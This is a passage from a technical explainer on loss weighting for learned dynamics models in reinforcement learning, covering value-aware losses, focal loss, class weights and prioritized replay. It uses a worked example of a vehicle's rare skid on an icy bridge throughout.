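Their own loss, VaGraM, avoids evaluating the value function at predicted states. It approximates the value near each recorded next state $s'_i$ by a straight line, so that the value error of a prediction $f_\theta(s_i,a_i)$ is roughly the slope of the value function times the prediction error. By itself this still allows distant solutions, because errors in different dimensions can cancel. Replacing the square of the sum by a sum of squares prevents that and gives the final loss:

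$$\sum_{i}\sum_{d}\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_d}\bigg|_{s'_i}\right)^2\left(f_\theta(s_i,a_i)_d - s'_{i,d}\right)^2$$

This is the ordinary squared error with a separate weight for each transition and each dimension $d$ of the state. The weight is the squared slope of the value function along that dimension, taken at the state the vehicle actually reached.

That choice fails when the value is constant throughout a hazard. Suppose the value falls by 1 unit per metre as the vehicle moves away from the centre of the bridge, and is 0 everywhere in the ditch.

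| Recorded outcome and prediction | Squared error | VaGraM | IterVAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing, predicted 0.2 m too far to the side | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Skid, predicted as a safe crossing | 25 | 0 | 10,000 |

The slope in the ditch is zero, so the skid adds nothing to VaGraM's loss, while it adds the full gap of 100 units, squared, to IterVAML's. Learned value functions are rarely exactly flat, so in practice the weight would be tiny instead of zero. Voelcker and colleagues mention in a footnote that the loss leaves out any dimension with a zero slope and that this rarely happens at more than a few points, but the skids in the bridge data are only a few points.

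Steep slopes cause the opposite problem. If skids ended on an embankment where the value falls by 20 units per metre, each would get 400 times the weight of a safe crossing. Since the weight depends on the recorded outcome, the fitted position would lie about 29% of the way to the skid instead of 0.1%. VaGraM's derivation assumes that transitions are nearly deterministic, and Voelcker and colleagues say it needs revisiting where randomness matters. Their implementation caps the size of the value gradient at its 95th percentile, because very large gradients destabilized training. The cap affects the steepest 5% of transitions, which would include a rare hazard of this kind.

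Their main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a standard algorithm (MBPO) that trains a policy on transitions generated by the model. They changed only the model's loss and repeated each setting 16 times. Full performance is a return of about 3,200.

| Setting | Likelihood | VaGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers of 200 units | near full performance | no different |
| Two layers of 64 units | could not keep the robot upright even briefly | almost full performance |
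| Five irrelevant state dimensions added | near full performance | about the same |
| Fifteen added | far below full performance | significantly higher than likelihood |
| Twenty added | no consistent balance | no consistent balance |

The pattern fits the theory of input weights, under which a value-based weight helps when model capacity is short and changes little otherwise. The irrelevant dimensions had jumpy, nonlinear dynamics that took up the likelihood model's capacity, while VaGraM gave them little weight once the value function had learned to ignore them. With twenty irrelevant dimensions, however, the value network could not separate them from the relevant ones.

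Part of VaGraM's gain over the likelihood models with small networks may come from predicting a single state rather than a distribution. Small single-state models that Voelcker and colleagues trained with plain squared error did considerably better than the likelihood models, though still worse than VaGraM. When irrelevant dimensions were added, the single-state models failed to achieve any significant return, so VaGraM's advantage there does come from its value weights.

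The results on other simulated robots were weaker. A bug made the experiments in an early version of the paper faulty. In the corrected experiments, which used eight runs, VaGraM matched likelihood training on HalfCheetah and Walker but was unstable on Ant, where the value gradients varied sharply from one transition to the next. Normalizing the value function fixed the problem on Ant but worsened performance on HalfCheetah and Walker.

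### Weights from the policy gradient, and negative results

The policy gradient, the direction in which the agent adjusts its policy to earn more reward, can also be used to measure how much a model error matters. D'Oro and colleagues (2020) kept the likelihood loss and weighted each transition by its effect on the policy gradient. Abachi and colleagues (2020) trained the model so that the policy gradient computed in it matches the one in the real environment. Both methods favor accuracy where it would change the next policy update. By the same logic, if a policy already avoids a bridge, its actions on the bridge have little effect on its return, so transitions there would get little weight.

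Other researchers trained the model directly to maximize the resulting policy's return. Nikishin and colleagues did this by differentiating through the entire policy optimization. In *Mismatched no more* (2022), Eysenbach and colleagues optimized the model and the policy jointly through a variational objective. In principle, training for the task reward removes objective mismatch. But Lambert and colleagues had reviewed earlier attempts, such as planners that pass the reward signal back through the model, and found them hard to scale to complex systems.

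Up to 2022, these methods performed poorly in practice. Lovatto and colleagues (2020) applied decision-aware losses to actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value function side by side, in a paper subtitled *When theory does not meet practice*. Later papers cite it as evidence that IterVAML is unstable. Voelcker and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neither the policy-based methods nor the Wasserstein approach had shown strong results beyond toy problems. In their own tests, IterVAML needed an added squared-error term to be stable on the pendulum, and even with that term it could not balance cartpole. Weighting each transition's squared error by the inverse of its value, similar to a proposal by Nair and colleagues, failed even on the pendulum.

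MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, was a value-aware method that had already succeeded on a large scale, learning Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. It trains its model partly by comparing the value it predicts several steps ahead with a value estimated from real play, and it works on learned features instead of raw states. The TD-MPC algorithms later applied the same kind of loss to continuous control.

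Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues revisited IterVAML with this type of architecture in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) and found it stable. It matched or outperformed the MuZero loss on simulated humanoid and dog robots, though on the humanoid it needed an auxiliary loss that trains the model to predict the next feature vector. The researchers attribute the instability in earlier comparisons to the lack of modern architectures and auxiliary losses.

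### Losses that remove the skid from a stochastic model

The same paper found a fault that bears directly on rare hazards. IterVAML needs the model's average value over next states, but in practice an algorithm estimates it from samples that the model generates. When the model is stochastic, meaning that it predicts a distribution, the expected loss from a single sample is

$$\text{(squared error in the average value)} + \mathrm{Var}_{p_\theta}\left(V(s')\right)$$

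The second term is the variance of the value across the model's own predictions. Minimizing the total loss favors models with too little variance, even with ample data. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated because its minimum is not always a correct model. This meaning differs from the calibration of probabilities. MuZero's loss has the same problem when its model is stochastic.

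On the bridge, a model that gives the skid probability $q$ has an average value of $100(1-q)$ and a variance of $100^2 q(1-q)$. The expected loss is then

$$100^2\left[(q - 0.001)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = 100^2\left[0.998\,q + 0.000001\right]$$

which is smallest at $q = 0$. The loss therefore trains the model to delete the skid, although ten skids are in the buffer and the model can represent them. Making the ditch worse does not help, since the cost multiplies both terms equally.

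Averaging over $K$ samples from the model divides the variance by $K$, and the best fit becomes

$$q = \frac{0.002K - 1}{2(K-1)}$$

or zero if this is negative. The model keeps no skid at all until it draws more than 500 samples per transition. At 1,000 samples it learns half the true rate.

The correction is to estimate the variance from the model's samples and subtract it from the loss. Two samples are enough, and the algorithm can draw as many as it needs from its own model. On average, the loss on the bridge is then $100^2(q-0.001)^2$, which is smallest when $q$ equals the true rate. The training signal for the skid is very noisy, however, because at the true rate only about one pair of samples in 500 contains a skid.

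MuZero-style losses have a second problem, because they train the value function and the model together. They pair a next state sampled from the model with an independent next state from the real data, and train the value of the sampled state towards the estimated value of the real one. Even with a perfect stochastic model of the bridge, the ditch would nearly always be paired with a safe crossing. If the vehicle reaches the ditch only from the bridge, the ditch's learned value would end up at the average, 99.9, and the ditch would look as good as the road. Correcting for the variance does not fix this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend the corrected loss for the model only, and ordinary temporal-difference learning for the value function.

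In tests on 1,000 small random environments, with models too limited to represent the dynamics fully, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted value, except when transitions were nearly deterministic. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved returns on the humanoid but made little difference on the dog. Both robots have deterministic physics, so the humanoid result concerns the randomness that the model itself adds.

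### A single state with the right average

Most MuZero-style systems avoid the variance problem by using deterministic models, which predict one next state. The 2025 paper proves that if the state space is connected and the dynamics and value function are continuous, there is a deterministic model whose predicted state always has the same value as the average over the true next states. Such a state exists because a continuous value function on a connected space takes every value between its extremes.

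The average value of crossing the bridge is 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 0 = 99.9. If the value falls by 1 unit per metre from the centre line, a vehicle standing safely on the bridge 10 cm off centre also has a value of 99.9. A deterministic model can predict this state for every crossing and have zero value-aware loss. If the detour is worth 99, the planner correctly crosses, so the model's regret is zero. But the model never predicts a skid, so its hazard recall is also zero.

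The model is correct only for the value function that trained it. If a new steep drop beside the road makes the ditch worth −4,900, the true average becomes 95.0 and the vehicle should take the detour. The old model still predicts a vehicle 10 cm off centre, worth 99.9, and the planner crosses at a loss of 4 units each time. A model with an accurate skid probability would only need the new value of the ditch. (An operator who wants to avoid the worst outcomes has the same difficulty, because the average contains no information about them.)

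The auxiliary losses that make these systems work in practice conflict with the theorem. A deterministic model trained to predict the next feature vector outputs the average outcome. If position is the only feature, that average is 5 mm towards the ditch, where the value is 99.995, so the model's expected loss from skidding is 0.005 units instead of 0.1. Average features give the right average value only when the value function is linear in the features, and this one isn't because it drops at the ditch.

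### Learning the weights

VaGraM computes its weights from a formula, whereas ROMI learns them. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning with Implicitly Differentiable Adaptive Weighting* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ROMI, which is for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Because policies exploit a model's mistakes, methods for this setting build in some pessimism.

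An earlier method, RAMBO, adds a term to the model's training objective meant to lower the policy's predicted value. Qiao and colleagues found this term hard to control. In their tests, RAMBO's own strength setting of 0.0003 had little effect, while 0.05 or 0.1 pushed the estimated values to extreme negative numbers.

ROMI takes its pessimism from nearby states. For each recorded next state $s'$, it samples points within a distance $\xi$ and takes the lowest value among them as the target for the model's average value:

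$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RVL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s \sim p_\theta}\left[V(\hat s)\right] - \min_{\tilde s \,:\, \|\tilde s - s'\| \le \xi} V(\tilde s)\right)^2\right]$$

A model trained only on the value-aware loss can predict states that have the right value but are physically wrong, and the errors compound over several steps. ROMI therefore trains the model by weighted likelihood and uses the value-aware loss only to choose the weights. A second network assigns a weight $w_\nu(s,a,s')$ to each transition. At the inner level, the model takes a gradient step on the weighted likelihood. At the outer level, ROMI differentiates through that step to find how each weight affected the value-aware loss, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. A transition gains weight if learning it more strongly brings the predicted values closer to their pessimistic targets.

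Qiao and colleagues tested ROMI on two standard sets of recorded data from simulated hopping, running and walking robots, using five random seeds. The table gives total normalized scores.

| Method | D4RL (12 datasets) | NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| ROMI | 953.5 | 472.2 |
| Count-MORL | 927.5 | not reported |
| MOBILE | 857.7 | 456.4 |
| RAMBO | 804.1 | 382.8 |
| CQL (no model) | 709.1 | 466.3 |

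ROMI scored 18.6% above RAMBO on D4RL and 23% above it on NeoRL. It beat the next-best method by under 3% on D4RL and by just over 1% on NeoRL, where the second-place method used no dynamics model.

It is unclear how much the learned weights contribute, because the ablation does not compare them with equal weights. Qiao and colleagues instead removed the weighted likelihood and trained two models on the value-aware loss alone. Prediction errors rose and scores fell, so the likelihood term matters. The method also takes more computation than RAMBO, and its user has to fix $\xi$ before training.

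On the bridge, the target for a safe crossing stays close to 100 while $\xi$ is below 5 m, too small to reach the ditch. Above 5 m, the samples can include the ditch, and the target drops to 0 for crossings that ended safely. Because the learned weight depends on the outcome, the method can raise the fitted probability of a skid far above 0.1% to meet that target. In the paper's test on the running robot, the estimated value declined steadily as $\xi$ rose from 0.01 to 10, without collapsing. A sudden jump is less likely in a smooth running task than on a road beside a ditch.

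### A value function trained without skids

All the value-based weights depend on the value function already being accurate at the hazard. Suppose the vehicle's value network has never trained on a state in the ditch. Its output there is extrapolated from nearby states and might be 95. A model that leaves out the skid then has a value-aware loss of $(0.001 \times 5)^2 = 0.000025$, instead of the 0.01 it would have with an accurate value. The penalty for missing the skid is 400 times too small, even if the buffer contains ten skids that likelihood training would have used.

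The error can also sustain itself. Many algorithms, including MBPO, train the value function largely on transitions that the model generates. A model that never predicts a skid never generates a visit to the ditch, so the value there goes uncorrected, and the value-aware loss barely penalizes the model for leaving out the skid. Voelcker and colleagues encountered this dependence between the two networks early in training, so they also trained the value function on real transitions. They started with only real data and raised the share of model-generated data to 95% over the first 40,000 real steps. At that share and a skid rate of 0.1%, one value update in 20,000 would use a real skid.

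The value-aware losses above also depend on how the system records the penalty for a skid. If it records a single negative reward at the moment of the skid, and a tow truck returns the vehicle to its route, the ditch has almost the same value as the road. These losses compare only the values of next states, so they would barely distinguish the two. The penalty would then have to come from the separately trained reward model. Fitted by squared error, that model learns the average penalty per crossing. That average is enough for a planner that maximizes average reward, but it does not predict individual skids.

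Engineers can avoid part of the problem by setting the values of known hazard states by hand, so that the low value of a wrecked vehicle does not have to be learned from wrecks. This works only for hazards someone has thought to list. Keeping an ordinary likelihood term alongside the value-aware one helps with some of the unlisted hazards, because it trains the model to fit a recorded skid even when the value function assigns the ditch a value of 95.

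## Weights taken from rarity or difficulty

Value-based weights fail when the value function assigns the wrong value to the ditch. Engineers can instead base weights on how rarely an outcome occurs or how badly the model predicts it. Neither kind of weight requires a value function or depends on how much harm a skid does.

### Class weights

Inverse-frequency weighting sorts transitions into classes, such as skids and safe crossings, and divides each transition's loss by its class's share of the data. On the bridge, this gives a skid 999 times the weight of a safe crossing, which raises the fitted skid probability to 50%, as calculated earlier. A milder version divides by the square root of the share. It gives a skid about 32 times the weight of a safe crossing, and the fitted probability is 3.1%, still far above both break-even rates (0.2% and 0.02%).

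In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) write the class-balanced loss as $-\alpha_t \log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and $\alpha_t$ is $\alpha$ for the rare class and $1-\alpha$ for the common one. Inverse frequencies would set $\alpha$ to 0.999 for skids, though they note that practitioners may also choose it by cross-validation. Whatever the value of $\alpha$, a safe crossing predicted with 60% confidence gets the same weight as one predicted with 99.9%.

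### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues wanted a loss that does distinguish the two. Their object detectors scan about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, and only a few contain an object. The network soon recognizes most of the background, but the small losses on all those easy locations add up and dominate training. Focal loss therefore multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

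$$\mathrm{FL}(p_t) = -\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\log p_t$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how quickly the loss on easy examples falls, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the class-balanced loss. Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 2$. At that setting, an example predicted with 90% confidence has a loss 100 times smaller than under cross-entropy, while one predicted with 50% or less has a loss at most 4 times smaller.

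Suppose a model gives every crossing of the bridge a 5% chance of a skid. The ten recorded skids then account for about 6% of the total loss under cross-entropy, and 95% under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ and no class weights.

Lin and colleagues' detector, trained with focal loss, scored an average precision of 39.1 on the COCO benchmark, higher than any earlier single model. They found that the exact form of the factor was unimportant and that class weights improved accuracy slightly.

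They also initialized the network to give the rare class a low probability, such as 1%, at the start of training. This made training more stable with either loss. Because the initialization doesn't change the loss, it doesn't change the best fit, so a dynamics model could use it for skids without distorting any probabilities.

### The probabilities that focal loss fits

Average precision depends only on how a detector ranks its candidates, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities are distorted. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that focal loss distorts them. The probabilities that minimize focal loss always rank the most likely outcome first, but for any $\gamma$ above zero they generally differ from the true ones. Focal loss is therefore not a strictly proper score, in the sense used earlier for forecasts.

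Let $p$ be the true skid probability and $q$ the model's. Without class weights, the expected loss is

$$-p\,(1-q)^{\gamma}\ln q \;-\; (1-p)\,q^{\gamma}\ln(1-q)$$

For $\gamma = 2$, setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$p\left[\frac{(1-q)^2}{q} - 2(1-q)\ln q\right] = (1-p)\left[\frac{q^2}{1-q} - 2q\ln(1-q)\right]$$

When the true rate $p$ is 0.1%, the fitted probability $q$ is 7.3%. If $q$ equaled the true rate, a safe crossing would have a $p_t$ of 0.999, and the focal factor would divide its loss by a million while leaving the loss on skids almost unchanged. The fitted probability therefore rises until the safe crossings have enough influence to balance the skids.

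| True probability | Fitted probability ($\gamma = 2$) | Factor by which the odds grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4.2% | 220 |
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 78 |
| 0.2% | 9.2% | 50 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 18 |
| 10% | 30.6% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

With a fitted skid probability of 7.3% and a skid penalty of 500, a planner computes an expected loss of 36 units per crossing, so it never crosses. The fitted probabilities still rank the risks correctly, but a tenfold difference in true probability, from 0.02% to 0.2%, shrinks to about a twofold difference. The distortion also depends on $\gamma$. For a true rate of 0.1%, the fitted probability is 2.3% with $\gamma = 1$ and 22% with $\gamma = 5$.

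In a yes-or-no prediction, focal loss always pulls the fitted probability towards 50%. With many possible outcomes, it can also make a model too certain. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the largest fitted probability is too low when it is above 50% and too high when it is below some smaller threshold. With $\gamma = 2$, that threshold is about 10%, and the largest probability is always too low from about 30% upwards. A model that spreads the vehicle's next position over a hundred bins could therefore be too certain on the open road and not certain enough on a narrow bridge.

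Since the distortion follows a known formula, it is possible to undo it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues define

$$\varphi(v) = (1-v)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\ln v$$

and the condition for the minimum then gives the true probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

$$p = \frac{q/\varphi(q)}{q/\varphi(q) + (1-q)/\varphi(1-q)}$$

For a fitted skid probability of 7.3%, the two terms are about 0.06 and 59.9, which recovers a probability of 0.1%. If training also used a class weight, the engineer then divides the odds by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that this kind of transformation significantly improved probability estimates on benchmark datasets.

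The formula is exact only if the network has reached the minimum of the loss. It also magnifies errors for rare events. When $p$ is near 0.1%, a small relative error in $q$ causes a relative error about three times as large in $p$. If the network outputs 8.7% instead of 7.3%, the recovered skid probability is 0.17% instead of 0.1%.

Mukhoti and colleagues (2020) reported that networks trained with focal loss give reliable confidence estimates, which seems to contradict this result. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain that deep networks are often overconfident, so focal loss's bias towards lower confidence can offset that error. The two errors need not be the same size for a hazard with a true rate of 0.1%.

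### Outcomes fixed by the state and action

The distortion disappears when the state and action determine what happens next. If a skid is certain, the expected loss is $-(1-q)^{\gamma}\ln q$, which reaches its minimum of zero only at $q = 1$. If a skid is impossible, the same argument gives $q = 0$. Focal loss then has the same best fit as cross-entropy and only changes which examples the network learns first.

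As with input weights, the effect of these weights depends on what the model receives as input. If black ice and wet tarmac look the same on camera, skids are random given the model's input, and focal loss makes the model overestimate their probability.

Focal loss may lose its effect in networks that fit every training example, as class weights do. For a classifier with a large scale $c$, the focal factor changes the loss on an example with margin $m$ from about $e^{-cm}$ to about $e^{-(\gamma+1)cm}$. This is about the same as cross-entropy with the scale multiplied by $\gamma+1$, so in the linear case long training should lead to the same largest-margin boundary for any $\gamma$.

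### Planning rules and rare rewards

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, used focal loss to train transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible at that point. In all five test domains, which included stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages, fixed rules determine when an action is possible and what it changes, so outcomes are certain.

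They set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.999, so an impossible action counts 999 times as much as a possible one. Impossible actions were not rare, because the researchers generated the training sequences by choosing possible and impossible actions from the domain equally often. The weight therefore does more than balance the classes. It heavily penalizes the network for calling an impossible action possible. Where the network is uncertain, it fits best by calling an action impossible whenever the chance of that exceeds 0.1%. Wrongly calling an action impossible is the safer mistake for a planner, since at worst it hides a route that exists.

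Their best architecture, which attends to the most recent relevant action, judged every action correctly in 95.8% to 99.9% of the test sequences on the larger versions of the five domains, where the sequences were longer than those in training. Two standard transformers did so in 24% to 58%. A planner that used the rules extracted from the best network solved 98% to 100% of its problems. These comparisons vary the architecture but not the loss, so they don't measure how much the weights contributed.

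Rarity weights are easier to apply to reward and termination than to a full next state, because a hazard often appears in the data as a rare penalty or the end of an episode. Nguyen and Lee (2025) applied them to reward and termination in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*. Their model builds on DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a latent world model. The agent plays grid games in which it must deliver a message and avoid an enemy, and a written manual describes each character.

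Wins are rare early in training, and losses become rare once the agent plays well. Nguyen and Lee therefore group episodes by their total reward, which is 1.5, −0.5 or −1 in these games. They multiply the losses for reward and for whether the episode continues by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{episodes in the buffer}}{\text{episodes with the same total reward}}}$$

If 90% of episodes end in a win and 5% in each of two types of loss, the weight is 1.05 for winning episodes and 4.5 for losing ones. Full inverse-frequency weights would be 1.1 and 20.

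How much this distorts the predictions depends on which loss term the weight multiplies. One term predicts the reward from a latent state that already includes the current observation. If that observation shows the agent standing on the enemy, the penalty is certain, so the weight has no effect on the best fit. Another term predicts rewards several steps ahead from imagined states. If the enemy's movements are uncertain there, the extra weight on lost games makes the model predict penalties too often.

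The agent won 100% of the simplest games and 35% of the hardest, while the best earlier methods won 88% and 32%. In a middle stage it won 52%, compared with 95% for an earlier method trained on gradually harder games. Nguyen and Lee also changed the encoder, removed the image decoder and drew episodes from the buffer with unequal probabilities, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the class weights.

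### Weights from motion

Video models have a related problem, because most pixels belong to a background that hardly changes. *Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators* (He, Zhang and colleagues) turns general video generators into simulators that respond to actions. It multiplies the usual loss on each element of the encoded video by a weight that increases with how much the element changes from one frame to the next, from 1 to a chosen maximum $c$.

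This weight is an outcome weight because it depends on the recorded next frame. If a pixel changes in 1% of otherwise identical cases and the change gets a weight of 10, the best squared-error prediction lies 9% of the way towards the changed value instead of 1%. In a deterministic game, the weight does not change the optimal prediction. On the icy bridge, it would make the model overestimate the probability of skids.

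The researchers tested three generators on videos of a robot arm pushing objects, with each generator predicting 15 frames from one. They measured quality by Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos (lower is better). The distance fell from 92.1 to 81.3 for Open-Sora, from 29.6 to 24.1 for Wan2.1 and from 60.8 to 59.6 for iVideoGPT. These gains also include the effect of a new module that feeds each frame's action into the network.

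He et al. tested the motion weight separately only by comparing training-loss curves for iVideoGPT. The unweighted loss stayed higher when the model was trained without the weight. Training directly on the unweighted loss should reach its lowest value, so the weight probably lowered it by speeding up training. The curves don't establish that the weight produces a better final model, or one that responds more accurately to actions.

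### Weights from confidence

*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a focal-style weight to software agents that use a language model to answer questions with a search tool or to shop on a simulated website. The same language model also serves as the agent's world model by learning to predict the text that comes back after each action. An earlier method, ECHO, gives all of that text equal weight in training, and Ran and colleagues make two changes to it.

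They keep only the sentences that make the agent's actual next response more likely, and they multiply the loss on the kept text by $(1-q)^{\gamma}$. Here $q$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the words, and $\gamma$ is 1. Training treats the weight as a constant and doesn't differentiate through it. For a single yes-or-no outcome, this changes the best fit to

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(\gamma+1)}$$

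With $\gamma = 1$, the model would report a 0.1% skid as 3.1%, and squaring the reported odds would recover the true ones.

The geometric mean also hides rare surprises. Suppose a message has 50 words, and the model predicts 49 of them with 99% probability and one, "icy", with 1%. The mean is then about 0.90, so the whole message gets a weight of only 0.10. If each word were weighted separately, "icy" would get 0.99.

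Unlike the other studies, this one tested the weight alone. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the smaller of the two main models. Multi-hop questions require the agent to combine several facts.

| Training | Single-hop questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 44.64 | 18.88 |
| All text, equal weights (ECHO) | 44.32 | 17.71 |
| All text, confidence weights | 44.45 | 20.31 |
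| Selected sentences, equal weights | 44.82 | 21.66 |
| Selected sentences, confidence weights | 45.77 | 22.06 |

Confidence weights alone improved multi-hop accuracy by 2.6 points over ECHO, and selecting sentences alone improved it by almost 4. Adding the weights to the selection gained another 0.4 points. However, a quarter of the multi-hop average comes from a test of only 125 questions, so two more correct answers there would account for the whole 0.4. The full method answered 12 more questions correctly than ECHO on this test, which accounts for more than half of its multi-hop advantage.

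The weight may also help by reducing the total influence of the prediction loss relative to the task reward, since it can never exceed 1. This reduction grows as the model improves. Training ECHO with a smaller constant weight would test this explanation. An appendix to the paper gives a different formula, in which the weight rises with confidence, so it is not entirely clear which version produced the results.

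### Difficulty is not importance

The main objection to weights based on difficulty is that an event can be hard to predict without mattering to the decision, such as the movement of leaves in the wind. With $\gamma = 2$, a coin flip has a focal factor of 0.25 and an outcome predicted with 99% confidence has a factor of 0.0001, so the coin flip gets 2,500 times as much weight. A network with limited capacity then fits noise and neglects predictable events that matter. The motion weight has the same weakness, because it emphasizes a waving tree over a pedestrian standing still at the kerb.

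Recording errors make the problem worse. Suppose cars never skid on dry roads, but a faulty sensor records a skid on one dry-road trip in a thousand. A model trained with cross-entropy predicts a 0.1% risk on dry roads, which is already too high. With focal loss it predicts 7.3%, the same as for the icy bridge, and the planner avoids every road. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of badly predicted examples because they may be outliers.

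Lin and colleagues' loss worked on the problem they designed it for, where the main difficulty was the huge number of easy examples. Similarly, in a deterministic simulator with the full state as input, a large error usually means the network has more to learn. The objection is strongest for data like a delivery vehicle's, which involves hidden ice, imperfect sensors and other drivers. The inverse formula can correct the inflated probabilities, but it can't recover the capacity the network used to fit noise.

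Another reply is to select by importance first and apply the difficulty weight only to what remains, as Ran and colleagues do. Their results support this order, since selection helped more than the weight did. They acknowledge that their measure of importance is limited because a sentence can agree with the agent's next action without having caused it. If an agent ignored an ice warning, the warning would probably score low, and training would drop it.

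For the bridge, an engineer could give the model a separate output that predicts only whether a crossing ends in a skid, and apply focal loss to that output alone. The leaves then get none of the extra weight. The formula above recovers the skid probability from this output, and the model learns the rest of the next state with ordinary likelihood. Someone still has to decide in advance that skids matter, because neither their rarity nor the model's error shows that they do.

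## Prioritized replay for training dynamics models

Prioritized replay changes which transitions enter a training batch, while class weights and focal loss change how much a transition counts once it is there. Under uniform sampling, most batches of the vehicle's crossings contain no skid, so a method that draws skids more often can learn from them sooner.

### The sampling rule and its correction

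The standard form of the method comes from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. Each stored transition $i$ has a priority $p_i$, and training draws it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ every transition is equally likely, and a larger $\alpha$ favors high-priority transitions more strongly. Schaul and colleagues worked on DQN, which learns the values of actions in Atari games without a dynamics model. Their priority is the size of the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted for a step and the reward it received plus the value it predicts for the next state. They add a small constant so that every transition can still be sampled. A variant that is less sensitive to outliers sorts transitions by error and uses 1 divided by a transition's rank as its priority. New transitions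 enter the buffer with the highest priority, so each gets replayed at least once.

They motivated the method with a toy problem in which an agent must choose the right action $n$ times in a row to earn a reward. Random play succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, so useful transitions are rare among many near-identical failures. An idealized learner that always replayed the most useful transition learned exponentially faster than one that replayed at random. On Atari, DQN with prioritized replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

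Prioritized sampling also changes what training converges to. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that it in effect replaces the loss function, and *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) describes the result as a shift in the distribution of next states. This shift is a side effect for a value function but more serious for a dynamics model, which is supposed to learn that distribution.

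Schaul and colleagues correct the bias by multiplying each drawn transition's update by an importance weight:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of stored transitions. With $\beta = 1$ the correction is complete, so a skid drawn 50 times as often as a safe crossing gets one fiftieth of the crossing's weight. They also divide all weights by the largest one so that the weights never enlarge an update. In their main settings, $\beta$ starts at 0.4 or 0.5 and rises to 1 by the end of training. They conjecture that a small bias does little harm before then, since the policy and the data are still changing.

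The correction weakens the extra emphasis that the sampling provided. Schaul and colleagues nevertheless see a benefit in combining the two when training neural networks. The network trains on a high-error transition many times but takes a small step each time, which is safer than one large step when the gradient is reliable only near the current parameters.

### The skid probability under prioritized sampling

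A transition's total influence is its sampling probability times its weight. This is proportional to $p_i^{\alpha(1-\beta)}$, so a partial correction is equivalent to a milder priority. Suppose the priority is the model's own loss, as in most world-model versions, and the model predicts only whether a crossing ends in a skid. If the true probability is $p$ and the model's is $q$, training settles where

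$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln(1/(1-q))}\right)^{\alpha(1-\beta)}$$

The table solves this for the icy bridge, where $p$ is 0.1%.

| Setting | Fitted skid probability |
|---|---|
| Any $\alpha$, full correction ($\beta = 1$) | 0.1% |
| $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.4$ | 0.9% |
| $\alpha = 0.7$, no correction | 2.8% |
| $\alpha = 1$, no correction | 5.2% |

If the penalty for a skid is 500 units, crossing is worthwhile only when the probability of a skid is below 0.2%, so every setting except full correction makes the planner refuse a bridge it should cross. These figures are upper estimates for an actual world model, because its loss also includes many other predictions that dilute the effect of the skid. As with focal loss, the distortion disappears when the state and action fully determine what happens next.

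### Drawing more often or weighting more heavily

Drawing a transition more often and multiplying its loss have the same average effect. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on transition $i$. Prioritized sampling produces the average gradient $\sum_i P(i)\,g_i$. Uniform sampling with each loss multiplied by $N P(i)$ produces

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i N P(i)\,g_i = \sum_i P(i)\,g_i$$

The noise around that average differs. For a single draw, the mean squared size of the gradient is

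$$\sum_i P(i)\,|g_i|^2 \quad\text{(sampling)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i N P(i)^2\,|g_i|^2 \quad\text{(weighting)}$$

so weighting multiplies each transition's contribution to the noise by $N P(i)$, the factor by which prioritized sampling would have raised its frequency. With ten skids at 50 times the weight of a safe crossing, that factor is about 48. If the skids produce nearly all of the gradient, weighting the loss gives about seven times the standard deviation of drawing them more often.

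Like loss weights, however, repeated draws add no information about skids and should lose their influence in networks that fit every training example.

World-model researchers mostly leave out the importance correction. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) all sample data by priority and then train on the ordinary loss, with no importance weight in the procedures they describe. The correction is still standard elsewhere. For example, *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on agents built from language and vision-language models, presents prioritized replay with $\beta$ rising to 1.

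### Curious Replay

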